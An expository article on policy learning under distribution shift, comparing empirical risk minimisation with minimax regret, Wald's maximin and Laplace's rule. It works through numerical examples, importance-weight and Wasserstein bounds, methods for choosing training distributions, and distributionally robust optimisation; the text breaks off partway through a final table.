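# Minimax regret and empirical risk minimisation for policy learning under distribution shift

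## Policies, risk and regret when conditions change

A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to an action, or to probabilities over actions. A thermostat has a very simple policy, but a warehouse robot that picks objects out of a bin has a complicated one, which engineers usually obtain by training. During training, a program adjusts the policy over many examples or simulated attempts until the results are good. The training distribution is the probabilities with which situations occur during training, and the test distribution is the probabilities with which they occur later, when someone uses or evaluates the policy. Distribution shift is any difference between the two, and a policy's results on a shifted test distribution are its out-of-distribution (OOD) performance.

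The robot's designers rarely know how objects will lie in the real bin, so they have to expect some shift when choosing a policy. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard approach in machine learning, selects the policy with the lowest average loss on the training sample. Minimax regret considers a stated set of conditions and selects the policy whose largest shortfall from the best achievable result under any of them is smallest. The two methods can select different policies even when there are only three policies and two conditions, as a later example shows.

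### Risk, return and regret

A loss is a number for how bad an output is, given the correct answer. The risk of a model f under a distribution P, written R(f, P), is its expected loss on cases drawn from P. Nobody can compute the risk exactly, because nobody holds the whole population. As Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2021), in *Dive into Deep Learning*, explain, practitioners therefore minimise the average over the n examples they have,

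(1/n) × [loss on example 1 + … + loss on example n],

and hope that this empirical risk is close to the real one. That is all ERM means.

Regret compares the same model with its rivals. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, define it as

Regret(f, P) = R(f, P) − the lowest R(g, P) of any g in the allowed class.

Anyone guessing the tosses of a fair coin is wrong half the time on average, so every guesser has a risk of 0.5 and a regret of zero. Regret is a model's risk minus the lowest risk that any allowed model can achieve, which removes the part of the loss that no allowed model could avoid. Regret therefore depends on which models are allowed, and adding one that is better than the current best raises the regret of all the others.

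Without distribution shift, ERM trained on a sample from P has small regret under P, by standard results that Agarwal and Zhang recall. Much of the theory of choosing policies from data covers only this case. In *Producing Policy Recommendations*, a review of that theory in economics, Opocher (2026) notes that the mainstream version assumes the policy will apply to the same population that was sampled.

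A policy is usually judged by its expected return, the average total reward it collects (many papers give later rewards less weight). Its risk is the negative of its expected return, and its regret in given conditions is the best expected return any allowed policy could reach there minus its own. In reinforcement learning, where a policy improves by trial and error, each attempt takes place in a level, which is one fully specified training environment, such as one maze layout. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) describes the common practice of domain randomisation, in which a designer specifies the parameters that may vary, the simulator draws their values at random for each attempt, and the policy is trained to do well on average.

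This is ERM with the same formula as above, except that levels replace examples and negative return replaces loss. One difference is that a policy's actions determine what it observes within a level, so the distribution over levels is fixed but the distribution over observations changes with the policy. The objective still has ERM's weakness, because, as Dennis and colleagues point out, a good average guarantees nothing about any specific, difficult setting of the parameters.

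### Frequencies, outcomes and missing cases

How much anyone can do about a shift depends on what has shifted.

In covariate shift the inputs occur with new frequencies while the relation between input and outcome stays put. This is the tractable case, because a case seen in training still teaches the right lesson and merely has the wrong weight in the average. Suppose 95% of training cases come from condition A and 5% from condition B, and the test distribution is half and half. Multiply the loss on each A case by 0.5/0.95, about 0.53, and the loss on each B case by 0.5/0.05, which is 10. The training average then estimates the test risk. These ratios are importance weights. They require some knowledge of the test distribution, though Zhang and colleagues note that unlabelled test inputs are enough to estimate them. (A close relative is label shift, in which the frequencies of the outcomes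 change and the inputs that go with each outcome do not, as when a disease becomes more common but has the same symptoms.)

A change in the outcome rule is worse because reweighting the training data can't correct for it. The same input now calls for a different answer, but every training example with that input has the old one. Zhang and colleagues call this concept shift and give the American names for soft drinks as a mild example, since the right word depends on the region. Their extreme example is a classifier for cats and dogs when the two labels swap overnight. The pictures don't change, so a classifier can't tell from them whether the labels have swapped. Learning a robust classifier is therefore impossible without some assumption about how the training and test distributions relate.

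When a test case lies outside the support of the training distribution, meaning that the training distribution gives it zero probability, the importance weight has a zero in the denominator. Zhang and colleagues mention a face detector that did well on all the benchmarks but failed on close-ups in which the face filled the whole image. The training data had no such pictures to give more weight to. Agarwal and Zhang rule these cases out by assuming that every test distribution is a reweighting of the training distribution.

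Real shifts can fall into more than one category. Zhang and colleagues classify training on photographs and testing on cartoons as covariate shift, but it is also a support problem, because cartoons have almost no probability in a collection of photographs. Some of them advised a startup that had the same problem. It wanted a blood test for a disease of older men, had plenty of samples from patients, and recruited university students as the healthy comparison group. A classifier could tell the two groups apart almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet. Zhang and colleagues call this extreme covariate shift and doubted that conventional methods could correct it. Their doubt seems justified, since the sample has few healthy older men to give more weight.

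A finite sample can also miss conditions that occur in the distribution it was drawn from. A condition with a probability of one in a thousand is absent from about 61% of samples of 500 cases. ERM chooses a policy by its average loss on the sample, so a condition absent from the sample has no effect on the choice.

### Three rules for choice under ignorance

Reweighting requires a test distribution, and often there is none. Decision theorists call this situation choice under ignorance, where the chooser can list the options and the possible states of the world but has no probabilities for the states. Three rules for making such choices are much older than machine learning, and Dennis and colleagues match each to a way of training policies.

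The oldest rule for choosing when the probabilities of the states are unknown is the principle of insufficient reason, credited to the French mathematician Laplace. A decision-maker with no reason to think one state more likely than another treats them all as equally likely and chooses the option with the best average outcome. Domain randomisation with uniform sampling applies this rule.

Maximin, which comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, takes the option whose lowest return is highest. Wald worked with losses, where the same rule minimises the largest expected loss, hence "minimax". Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, traces the idea from a 1939 paper to Wald's 1950 book *Statistical Decision Functions*. Along the way, Wald recast the statistician's problem as a game against Nature, who picks the true state. Wald's defence, which Giocoli rightly calls timid, was only that when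 Nature's choice is unknown, it is "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if Nature wanted to do the most damage, though Wald did not think it does.

Minimax regret is due to Leonard J. Savage, who set it out in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), a review of Wald's book. In each state, an option's shortfall is the best return any option could have given minus the return it does give. The rule is to choose the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Savage called the shortfall "loss" and disliked the word "regret", which seemed too charged with emotion and might suggest that the chooser always learns the size of the mistake afterwards, but the word remained in use. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) disclaims most of the originality. Wald had treated as typical those problems in which the best option in every state has zero loss, and in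 those problems Wald's minimax rule and minimax regret coincide.

Where minimax regret and Wald's maximin criterion disagree, Savage thought maximin untenable. He gave the example of a ladder whose owner suspects a defect. A new ladder costs 1 unit whatever the state of the old one. Using the old one brings a gain of 1 if it is sound and an injury worth −10 if it is not. Under maximin, the owner buys a new ladder. Suppose the owner can first test the old ladder for free, with a test that is right 99 times in 100. If the ladder is defective, trusting the test gives an expected return of 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10) = −1.09. This is slightly worse than the −1 from buying a new ladder, so under maximin the owner ignores the test. The same happens with any imperfect test. Under minimax regret, the owner trusts the test, because doing so has an expected regret of at most 0.09, while throwing away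 a sound ladder has a regret of 2. This is a serious objection to maximin for anyone who hopes to learn from data.

Savage did not end up advocating minimax regret. The preface to the 1972 edition of his book lists minimax rules among the ill-founded devices of statistics. In *Games Against Nature*, Milnor (1951) examined such criteria by the axioms they satisfy. Dennis and colleagues use his terminology for the three rules.

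### Three policies and two conditions

Suppose condition A is easy and condition B is hard, and training has produced three candidate policies.

| | Return in A | Return in B | Average with 95% A | Lowest return | Regret in A | Regret in B | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 10 | 0 | 9.5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Policy 2 | 8 | 2 | 7.7 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Policy 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.95 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

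The best return is 10 in A and 3 in B, and a policy's regret in each is that best return minus its own. A developer who averages over training data that are 95% A chooses policy 1, which is useless in B. Maximin leads to policy 3, which returns 6 units less than policy 1 in A but 1 unit more than policy 2 in B. Minimax regret leads to policy 2.

The principle of insufficient reason gives the conditions equal weight, so policies 1 and 2 tie with an average return of 5. Worse, the result depends on how the developer lists the conditions. If the developer splits B into two kinds of hard case with the same returns, A's weight falls from a half to a third. Policy 2 then averages 4 and the others 3.33. This split does not change the results of maximin or minimax regret.

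Maximin has a different weakness, the one behind the ladder story. A bonus that is unaffected by the policy can change which policy it selects. If every return in B rises by 5, the lowest returns become 5, 7 and 4, and maximin switches from policy 3 to policy 2. The regrets don't change, nor does the order of the averages under any fixed weights.

If the weight on A is p, the three averages are 10p, 2 + 6p and 3 + p. Policy 1 is best when p is above 0.5, policy 2 when p is between 0.2 and 0.5, and policy 3 when p is below 0.2. A developer can therefore get the same choice as minimax regret or maximin by changing the training distribution and still maximising the average. Training on a mixture with 35% A selects policy 2, as minimax regret does, and training on 10% A selects policy 3, as maximin does.

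For fixed weights, average regret equals a constant (the average of the best returns) minus average return, so minimising one is the same as maximising the other. The two objectives can favour different policies only when the worst case replaces the average. According to Giocoli, Wald showed that under fairly general conditions a minimax solution is also a Bayes solution, meaning that it has the best average for some assignment of probabilities to the states. Those probabilities are hard to find in practice when there are millions of possible levels and no table of returns. In reinforcement learning, a player called the teacher searches for them by choosing the training distribution.

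If B makes up 5% of future cases, policy 2 earns 7.7 on average against 9.5 for policy 1, so the developer gives up 1.8 per use to cut the largest regret from 3 to 2. That may not be worthwhile. Savage's 1954 book shows how bad such choices can get with the example of an even-money bet that internal combustion engines would be obsolete in American cars by 1970. Minimax regret recommends tossing a coin to decide whether to take the bet, although any sensible person had a firm opinion, because the rule ignores the chooser's beliefs about how likely the states are. Savage found the rule acceptable mainly where the largest regret it leaves is small compared with what the alternatives risk.

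Adding a policy that is not chosen can also change which policy minimax regret selects. If we add a policy 4 that returns 0 in A and 9 in B, the best return in B becomes 9, and the largest regrets of the four policies are 9, 7, 6 and 10. Minimax regret now selects policy 3 instead of policy 2, although the returns of both are unchanged and policy 4 ranks last. Savage compares this to telling the butcher that, since there is goose, one will have duck instead of chicken. In policy learning, the class of allowed policies is therefore part of the objective, and two developers with the same data but different classes can correctly arrive at different answers.

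Randomising among the original three policies can give a lower worst-case regret than any one of them. Choosing policy 1 with probability one quarter and policy 2 with probability three quarters gives an expected return of 8.5 in A and 1.5 in B. The expected regret is then 1.5 in both conditions, compared with a worst case of 2 for policy 2 alone. No other mixture has a lower worst-case expected regret. With equal weights on A and B, the average regrets of the three policies are 1.5, 1.5 and 3, so every mixture averages at least 1.5 and must have an expected regret of at least 1.5 in A or B.

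Randomising between the policies would not help under a single known distribution because, as Savage observes, a weighted mean cannot exceed its largest term. It helps only because the condition is unknown, and only in expectation. The system still runs policy 1 one time in four, and if condition B holds, its regret is then 3.

Choosing a training distribution is also not enough when the best policy randomises. Policies 1 and 2 tie under the equal weights that prove the mixture optimal, so averaging alone gives no reason to mix them in proportions of one quarter and three quarters. Dennis and colleagues give a harder case for policies that do not randomise. In their table, one policy returns 75 and succeeds in every setting, while five others have expected returns that average 80 across the five under any distribution over settings. At least one of the five therefore beats the safe policy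 on average under any training distribution, so a developer who averages would never choose the safe policy. But choosing uniformly at random among the five gives an expected return of 80 in every setting, so the safe policy is preferable only if guaranteed success is worth more than the returns in the table show.

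## How the training distribution affects accuracy on other distributions

ERM keeps the average loss low under the training distribution P. How far this carries over to a test distribution Q is easiest to work out when Q contains only cases that P also produces, but at different frequencies.

### How much risk can grow when frequencies change

Write w(x) for the importance weight of a case x, the ratio of its probability under Q to its probability under P. Suppose that no weight exceeds B, that the loss is never negative, and that the correct outputs stay the same. Then

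R(f, Q) = average under P of w(x) × loss(x) ≤ B × average under P of loss(x) = B × R(f, P).

The test risk is at most B times the training risk. In the earlier example, the share of the hard condition rises from 5% in training to 50% in testing, so the largest weight is 10. A classifier with a training risk of 2% then has a test risk of at most 20%. It reaches that limit if all its errors fall in the hard condition, where it would be wrong 40% of the time. The same derivation works for policies once the designer converts returns into non-negative costs, for instance by subtracting each return from the highest possible one.

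Regret obeys the same bound only under a further condition. Suppose the allowed class contains one predictor that has the lowest possible expected loss on every single input. That predictor is best under any reweighting, and the regret of f is the average amount by which f does worse. This amount is never negative on any input, so weights of at most B give

Regret(f, Q) ≤ B × Regret(f, P).

A very flexible model under covariate shift comes close to meeting the condition. The three policies in the earlier table don't meet it, because the easy and hard conditions have different best policies. Policy 1 has the highest average return on the training mixture, so its regret there is zero, and B times that regret is also zero, but its regret in the hard condition alone is 3.

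The bound is nearly useless for rare cases. If a condition makes up one training case in a thousand and the test distribution consists of nothing else, B is 1,000, and a training error of 1% gives an upper limit of 1,000% on the test error. To guarantee an error of at most 10% in the rare condition, a developer would have to show that the training error is at most 0.01%, which takes about 30,000 fresh cases without a mistake (at 95% confidence). About 30 of those cases would come from the rare condition, and 30 correct answers there would support the same conclusion on their own. The average loss also puts little weight on the rare condition during training. A classifier that fails on every rare case and on nothing else has a risk of 0.001, so learning the rare condition lowers the average loss by at most that much.

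Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing to any diverse distribution*, give an additive bound for losses between 0 and 1. The risks under two distributions differ by at most the total absolute difference between their densities. For the one-in-a-thousand condition that difference is 1.998, so the bound is uninformative, because no loss exceeds 1. They also warn that such bounds may not match experimental results, citing a study in which a related theory was of little use for predicting generalisation.

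### Distance between distributions

Importance weights don't depend on how similar two cases are. If a robot has practised on boxes between 10 and 20 centimetres wide, a box of 20.5 centimetres has an infinite weight, although it is almost the same as one the robot knows. *Learning Where to Learn* (Guerra, Nelsen and Yang, 2025) therefore measures the shift by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

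Their bound needs a limit on how fast outputs can change. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest change in its output per unit of change in its input. If the true function has constant L and the model has constant M, then

average test error ≤ average training error + (L + M) × Wasserstein distance.

The proof is short. When the input moves by one unit, the true output moves by at most L and the model's output by at most M, so the gap between them changes by at most L + M. Pair every test case with a training case in the way that keeps the average distance smallest, apply this to each pair, and take the average. (For squared errors there is a similar bound, with a multiplier that also grows with the size of the inputs.)

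Suppose the box widths are spread evenly from 10 to 20 centimetres in training and from 11 to 21 in testing, so the Wasserstein distance is 1 centimetre. If the correct grip opening and the model's output each change by at most 1 centimetre per centimetre of width, a model with no training error has an average test error of at most 2 centimetres. The B-fold bound gives no guarantee in this case. The 2-centimetre bound is loose, however, because the model makes no errors up to 20 centimetres and is wrong by at most 2 centimetres at 21, so its average test error is at most 0.1 centimetres.

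The bound also requires the true function to be smooth and the same in training and testing. The correct grip opening is a smooth function of the box's width, but whether the grip holds may not be a smooth function, since one more centimetre can be enough to drop the box, and a function that jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant. As Guerra and colleagues acknowledge, the result applies equally to any model, trained or not. Sharper bounds for trained models would need estimates of their smoothness and in-distribution error, which are hard to get.

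### Choosing where to sample

A developer who can obtain the correct output for any input can choose the training inputs, and this choice can greatly affect accuracy. Guerra and colleagues give an example from electrical impedance tomography, which infers the conductivity inside an object from voltages and currents on its boundary. They trained four neural networks, each on voltage patterns from a different narrow band of frequencies, and tested all four on a range 13 times as wide.

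| Training band (test range: 0.5π to 7π) | Error in the training band | Error over the test range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5π to π | 0.034 | 0.796 |
| 3.5π to 4π | 0.081 | 0.078 |
| 5π to 5.5π | 0.021 | 0.066 |
| 6.5π to 7π | 0.017 | 0.132 |

Each band leaves out twelve thirteenths of the test range, so B is infinite in all four cases, yet the test errors differ by a factor of 12. The network with the lowest error in its own band came third over the full range. Distance along the frequency axis explains only some of these differences. The band from 3.5π to 4π is the closest to the test range, but the network trained on 5π to 5.5π did slightly better. Only one network was trained per band, so that small difference could be due to chance in training, but chance is not a plausible explanation for the far larger error of the network trained on the lowest band.

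To choose the training distribution systematically, Guerra and colleagues assume a known family of test distributions, with a probability for each. They minimise the average squared error over the family rather than the worst-case regret, so a good result on one test distribution can make up for a bad result on another. They observe that averaging over the family is equivalent to testing on a single mixture of its members. With unlimited data, a developer who trains on that mixture therefore gets the best model in the class, because the training loss and the target are the same quantity. A specially designed training distribution can help only if the developer can't sample from the mixture or can't get enough labels.

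Their first algorithm treats the task as bilevel optimisation, in which one optimisation problem contains another. The inner problem is ordinary ERM on the current training distribution. The outer problem adjusts that distribution, which has a few parameters such as the covariance of a Gaussian. Each round has these steps:

1. Draw inputs from the current training distribution, label them and fit the model.
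2. Calculate how the average test error would change if each input became slightly more probable. This derivative is the model's error at the input multiplied by an auxiliary function, which the algorithm computes from the model's errors on the test distributions.
3. Move the parameters of the training distribution a small step in the direction that lowers the average test error.

If a model fits its training data perfectly, the error in step 2 is zero at every training input and the distribution stops changing. Guerra and colleagues therefore expect this form of the method to fail for models with far more parameters than data points, such as many neural networks. They suggest setting aside some of the data for step 2. They tested the method with kernel regression, which predicts from the similarity between a new input and the training inputs, and added a penalty that prevents a perfect fit.

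In those tests, the models approximated standard mathematical functions, and the test family consisted of ten Gaussians with randomly drawn means and covariances. The baseline was ERM on a Gaussian with identity covariance, and the algorithm could change only the covariance. Both versions trained on 16,384 examples. A perfect model has an error of 0, and a model that always outputs zero has an error of 1.

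| Target function | Number of inputs | Error with fixed distribution | Error with optimised distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ishigami | 3 | 0.980 | 0.872 |
| Sobol G | 2 | 0.688 | 0.016 |
| Friedmann-1 | 5 | 0.754 | 0.144 |
| Friedmann-1 | 8 | 0.919 | 0.442 |
| Friedmann-2 | 4 | 0.892 | 0.104 |
| Friedmann-2 | 5 | 0.902 | 0.320 |

These are averages over ten runs, and the standard deviations are at most 0.014, so the improvements are not noise. However, the comparison is biased in the method's favour. The search for the distribution also needs labels, usually 250 per round, so 50 rounds use 12,500, almost as many as the final fit. Guerra and colleagues describe the gains as more modest once they count these labels. The algorithm also uses the correct outputs for 500 inputs from each of the ten test distributions. A developer who has those 5,000 labels could train on them directly, and ERM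 on a mixture of the test distributions would have been a harder baseline to beat than ERM on a standard Gaussian.

The second algorithm minimises the Wasserstein bound instead of the test error and works with any class of models, including neural networks. It alternates between training the model on the current distribution and updating that distribution with the model held fixed. In the update, it searches for the distribution that minimises the sum of the model's error under that distribution and the penalty for distance from the test distributions. This moves probability towards inputs on which the model already does well, as long as they are not too far from the test distributions, whereas a teacher that maximises the learner's regret moves probability towards inputs on which that regret is high.

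The bound can't rise from one round to the next, but the test error it limits can. The bound also contains Lipschitz constants, which are unknown in practice. In one experiment, Guerra and colleagues estimated them from the steepest change they found between sampled pairs of inputs. Such an estimate can be too low but never too high, so the quantity the algorithm minimised may not have been an upper bound.

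The algorithm still worked in both of the paper's tests. In the first, which learned a map from boundary currents to boundary voltages and used 64 test distributions, the average test error fell over ten rounds in 80 independent runs. In the second, which learned a map from the conductivity of a medium to the resulting flow, the relative test error settled at about 4%, with 20 test distributions and 13 runs. The algorithm tuned only one number in each test, a frequency in the first and a mean shift in the second. It is unknown whether this scales to distributions with thousands of parameters, and the paper lists low-dimensional families as a limitation.

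Developers of language models face the same design problem on a larger scale. In *Bilevel Optimization to Learn Training Distributions for Language Modeling under Domain Shift*, Grangier, Ablin and Hannun adjust the distribution of a large web corpus using a small sample of text from the intended application, and report results that compare favourably with other domain adaptation methods. According to Yang, in *Training Distribution Optimization in the Space of Probability Measures*, the best training distribution depends jointly on the model class, the accuracy measure and the function to be learned, so a distribution designed for one model may not suit another.

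### When training should not match testing

When data are limited, the best training distribution for a known test distribution can be a different distribution, even in very simple problems. Many practitioners assume that it is the test distribution itself, which is true with unlimited data and computation, for the reason given above for the mixture.

Suppose the output is a constant slope times the input x, plus noise, and test inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1. A developer collects n labels and estimates the slope by least squares. The variance of the estimate is the noise variance divided by the sum of x² over the training inputs. That sum is about n/3 if the training inputs are spread evenly like the test inputs, and n if half are at −1 and half at 1. The mismatched design therefore cuts the expected squared error on the test distribution to a third. This advantage depends on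 the relation being a straight line, since a sample taken only at the ends can't be used to detect a curve.

Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derive a formula for such effects in a much larger class of models. It covers very wide neural networks, whose training behaves like kernel regression. They split the target function into component patterns, which depend on the kernel and on the training distribution. With P training examples, the model recovers on average a fraction

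Pη / (Pη + κ)

of a component. Here η is the component's eigenvalue, which measures how easily the kernel picks it up, and κ is a number that depends on P, on the strength of the penalty and on all the eigenvalues together. A component with Pη = κ is half learned, and those with much smaller eigenvalues are hardly learned at all.

The error formula from Canatar and colleagues depends on the test distribution through what they call the overlap matrix. Each entry is the average, under the test distribution, of the product of two components. The matrix is the identity when the training and test distributions match. Otherwise, the formula adds a correction to the error for matching distributions. This correction can be positive or negative, and it is negative when the test distribution gives little weight to places where the unlearned components are large. The derivation uses the replica method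 from statistical physics, which is not rigorous, but the formula's predictions agreed closely with simulations.

Canatar and colleagues used 1,000 images of handwritten eights and nines to show that a mismatch between training and test distributions can either lower or raise error. Keeping the training distribution fixed, they searched for test distributions that lowered the predicted error and for others that raised it. Over 35 trials, trained networks had lower error on the first kind and higher error on the second, as the formula predicted. The experiment shows that some test distributions are easier than the training distribution. This is limited evidence against matching the two, because a developer usually has a fixed test distribution and wants to know what to train on. For that problem, Canatar and colleagues give each available image a training probability, use the formula to predict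 the error on the fixed test distribution, and use the gradient of that prediction to improve the probabilities. They also describe examples from linear regression in which confining the training inputs to fewer dimensions improves generalisation.

A mismatch between training and test distributions can improve accuracy even when the learner is the best efficient one for each training distribution, so the benefit need not come from a poor learning method. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (Pérez-Guijarro, 2025) shows this under the assumption that one-way functions exist. For some problems, an efficient learner can then reach any desired accuracy by training on one particular distribution, but no efficient learner can do so by training on the test distribution itself. A learner is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the problem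 size. One-way functions are easy to compute and hard to invert, and most experts believe they exist, although nobody has proved it.

The construction starts with a family of functions, each of which maps an n-bit string to a single bit and has its own secret n-bit key. Anyone with the key can compute the function quickly. Under the cryptographic assumption, no efficient learner without the key can use the function's values on random inputs to predict new values much better than chance. Pérez-Guijarro then changes each function on n special inputs, so that its value on the i-th special input is the i-th bit of the key.

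Let the test distribution be uniform over all inputs, with n = 100. The special inputs then have a total probability of 100/2¹⁰⁰, or about 8 in 10²⁹, so matched training data will almost certainly never contain one. A learner that trains only on the special inputs sees all of them after about 520 random draws on average, gets the key from them and can then compute the function on every input. Its test error is practically zero, even though the B-fold bound gives no guarantee for it because nearly all test inputs have zero probability in training.

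The matched data contain enough information, so the only obstacle is computational. With a modest number of examples, a learner with unlimited time could try all 2¹⁰⁰ keys and keep one that fits the sample.

Pérez-Guijarro acknowledges that this construction is contrived. The first version of the theorem is even more so, because the training distribution itself encodes the hidden information. A special input has one probability if the corresponding bit is 0 and twice that probability if it is 1, so the learner decodes the message by counting how often each input appears. In general, nobody could generate such a sample efficiently. The version with the key avoids this problem. The same training distribution works for every key, so whoever chooses it only needs to know where the informative inputs are, not the answer. Whether any natural problem has this structure is an open question. The theorem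 refutes the claim that matching is always best for an efficient learner, but it gives no reason to expect mismatch to help in an ordinary problem.

### Uniform training against diverse test distributions

A developer who doesn't know the test distribution can't match the training distribution to it. Loukas and colleagues assume only that test inputs come from a known domain and that the test distribution is sufficiently diverse. They measure diversity by entropy, which is highest when a distribution spreads its probability evenly. Their ambiguity set contains every distribution whose entropy is at most γ below that of the uniform distribution. This includes a uniform distribution on a fraction e^(−γ) of the domain, so with γ = log 2, all test inputs may come from one half of the domain.

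Their main theorem concerns classifiers with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. It assumes that a learner can reach the same error rate, below one half, on whichever training distribution it gets. The highest error that any classifier with that training error rate can have on any diverse test distribution is then lowest when the training distribution is uniform.

An example shows why. Divide the domain into ten equally large regions, and let the training distribution give 19% to each of the first five and 1% to each of the others. A classifier with a training error of 5% could be wrong everywhere in the last five regions, which make up half the domain, and a test distribution confined to that half would give an error of 100%. After uniform training, a 5% error can cover only 5% of the domain. The worst test distribution with γ = log 2 then puts about 45% of its probability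 on that part and spreads the rest evenly, so the error is 45%. (The general bound that Loukas and colleagues derive gives 46% here.)

Even the optimal training distribution therefore leaves room for a ninefold increase in error. The possible increase grows with the number of dimensions. If test inputs cover only half the range of each of 20 independent features, they occupy about a millionth of the domain, and the uniform error must be below one in a million to rule out complete failure on them. Loukas and colleagues conclude that robustness to every diverse shift is realistic only if γ stays small.

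The theorem depends heavily on the assumption of equal error rates. Uniform samples from the space of all possible images would be almost entirely noise, and a learner with a fixed budget might do far worse on them than on photographs. Loukas and colleagues state that the theorem ignores the model's built-in preferences, such as those from its architecture, and the difference between average loss on a sample and true risk. They also consider it less relevant to a developer who has some information about the test distribution, even if only unlabelled inputs. What counts as uniform also depends on how the inputs are described. A distribution that is uniform over frequencies is not uniform over wavelengths, much as splitting one condition into two changed the result of the principle of insufficient reason.

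A similar result for regression doesn't depend on entropy. *On Minimizing the Training Set Fill Distance in Machine Learning Regression* considers how to pick a small training set from a large pool of unlabelled inputs. The fill distance is the largest distance from any input in the pool to the nearest one in the training set. The paper's upper bound on the largest expected error grows linearly with the fill distance, which favours a training set that leaves no large gaps in the pool.

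Most developers have to work with data that are far from uniform. As a remedy, Loukas and colleagues first propose gentle finetuning, which means starting from a pretrained model and changing its weights as little as possible. Their supporting theorem is about a probability distribution over models. It bounds the error on any diverse test distribution by the error on the finetuning sample plus twice the distance between the distributions over models before and after finetuning. It assumes that, before finetuning, every label is equally likely on every input.

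That last assumption makes the bound very weak. In a problem with two classes, such models are wrong half the time on average, whatever the inputs. Finetuning that moves the distribution over models by some distance lowers the training error by at most that distance, but adds twice that distance to the bound. The bound therefore can't fall below one half, the error rate of random guessing, so support for gentle finetuning has to come from experiments.

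The second remedy, rebalancing, uses a separate model to estimate the training density p(x). ERM then weights each example in proportion to 1/p(x), so that the weighted sample resembles a uniform one. This is importance weighting with the uniform distribution as the target. If some weights are very large, the result may depend on a handful of examples, since one with a weight of 1,000 counts as much as a thousand with a weight of 1. Loukas and colleagues prove a bound that includes this trade-off between making the sample more uniform and avoiding large weights, and they suggest capping or smoothing the weights.

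In a synthetic task with 500 training points, the worst-case error fell as the training distribution was spread more widely. Rebalancing reduced it further at every sample size tested, so a larger sample did not remove the need for it. The results on real images are mixed. When the task was to recognise animals in photographs from wildlife cameras absent from the training data, ERM reached 31.0, plain rebalancing 31.5 and the best variant 35.5 on a score that gives each species equal weight. (The accuracy figures for unseen cameras are hard to trust, because in all four rebalancing variants they exactly match the figures for familiar cameras, including the standard deviations.) When the task was to estimate wealth from satellite images of unseen countries, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.78 for ERM, 0.75 for plain rebalancing and 0.78 for the better variant. Many of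 the images from the new countries were unlike anything in the training set, and reweighting can't make up for that.

A third task tested both remedies together on images of handwritten digits. The digits' colour usually agrees with the label in training but usually disagrees in the hardest test group. ERM classified 10% of that group correctly, about what a model would achieve using colour alone. Choosing the model that had moved least from its starting weights raised this to 11%, and adding plain rebalancing raised it to 12%. Two further refinements to the density estimate raised accuracy to 37% (with a standard deviation of almost 11 points), which is still below the 50% expected from random guessing. Loukas and colleagues selected the best configurations by trying many settings. On some other datasets, the density estimates were so poor that rebalancing did not help.

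## Minimax regret as a game over reweighted data

A developer who doesn't know the test distribution may still be able to list candidates for it. For example, a hospital group opening a clinic might expect the new patients to resemble those of one of its six existing clinics, without knowing which. The set of test distributions that a method protects against is called its ambiguity set, which here has six members. Robust methods choose the model whose worst result over that set is least bad, but they differ in how they measure a bad result.

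Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the largest risk over the ambiguity set. This is Wald's minimax rule with distributions in place of states of nature. Agarwal and Zhang's minimax regret optimisation (MRO) minimises the largest regret instead.

The developer usually has data only from the training distribution, so Agarwal and Zhang describe each candidate distribution by its importance weights w. They estimate the risk of a model f under that distribution by the model's weighted average loss on the sample, R̂(f, w).

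MRO on a sample then has three steps:

1. For each candidate, run weighted ERM and record the lowest weighted average loss that any allowed model reaches.
2. Subtract this baseline from R̂(f, w) to estimate the regret of a model f under that candidate.
3. Choose the model whose largest estimated regret is smallest.

A developer without a list can use every reweighting in which no weight exceeds B. The largest amount by which the risk of f can exceed that of a rival g is then the average difference in their losses over the 1/B of cases where f does worst compared with g. This average is convenient to compute, but the set allows reweighting by outcome as well as by input. With B = 2 and a fair coin, the ambiguity set includes a distribution in which every toss comes up heads. Agarwal and Zhang point out that this calculation doesn't carry over to covariate shift. Their main results assume a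 finite list of candidates.

### Noise and the choice between risk and regret

DRO and MRO can choose different predictors when some distributions are noisier than others. Agarwal and Zhang give an example with two distributions of a single number. In the quiet distribution the number is always 0.1, and in the noisy one it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The loss is squared error, and the only predictors allowed are predictor 1, which always outputs 0.3, and predictor 2, which always outputs 0.6.

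| | Risk, quiet | Risk, noisy | Largest risk | Regret, quiet | Regret, noisy | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor 1 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Predictor 2 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

Every constant output has a risk of at least 0.25 in the noisy distribution, because every outcome there is 0.5 away from the mean. The largest risks in the table consist mostly of this unavoidable 0.25. DRO selects predictor 2, and MRO selects predictor 1. Predictor 2's risk is 0.03 lower than predictor 1's in the noisy distribution but 0.21 higher in the quiet one.

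If a predictor may output any number from 0 to 1, DRO outputs 0.5. The risk is then 0.25 in the noisy distribution and 0.16 in the quiet one, and any other output would raise the larger of these. DRO would output the same number if the quiet distribution were not in the set. MRO outputs 0.3, halfway between the two means, with a regret of 0.04 in both. DRO would also output 0.3 if the two distributions had the same unavoidable risk, since subtracting the same constant from every risk doesn't change which is largest. For policies, a condition in which every allowed policy earns little has the same effect as noise.

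Agarwal and Zhang themselves give an example in which regret is not the better criterion. It has three models and two distributions, here called north and south. Model 3's risk in the north is 0.5 plus a small amount, taken as 0.01 in the table.

| | Risk, north | Risk, south | Largest risk | Regret, north | Regret, south | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
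| Model 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
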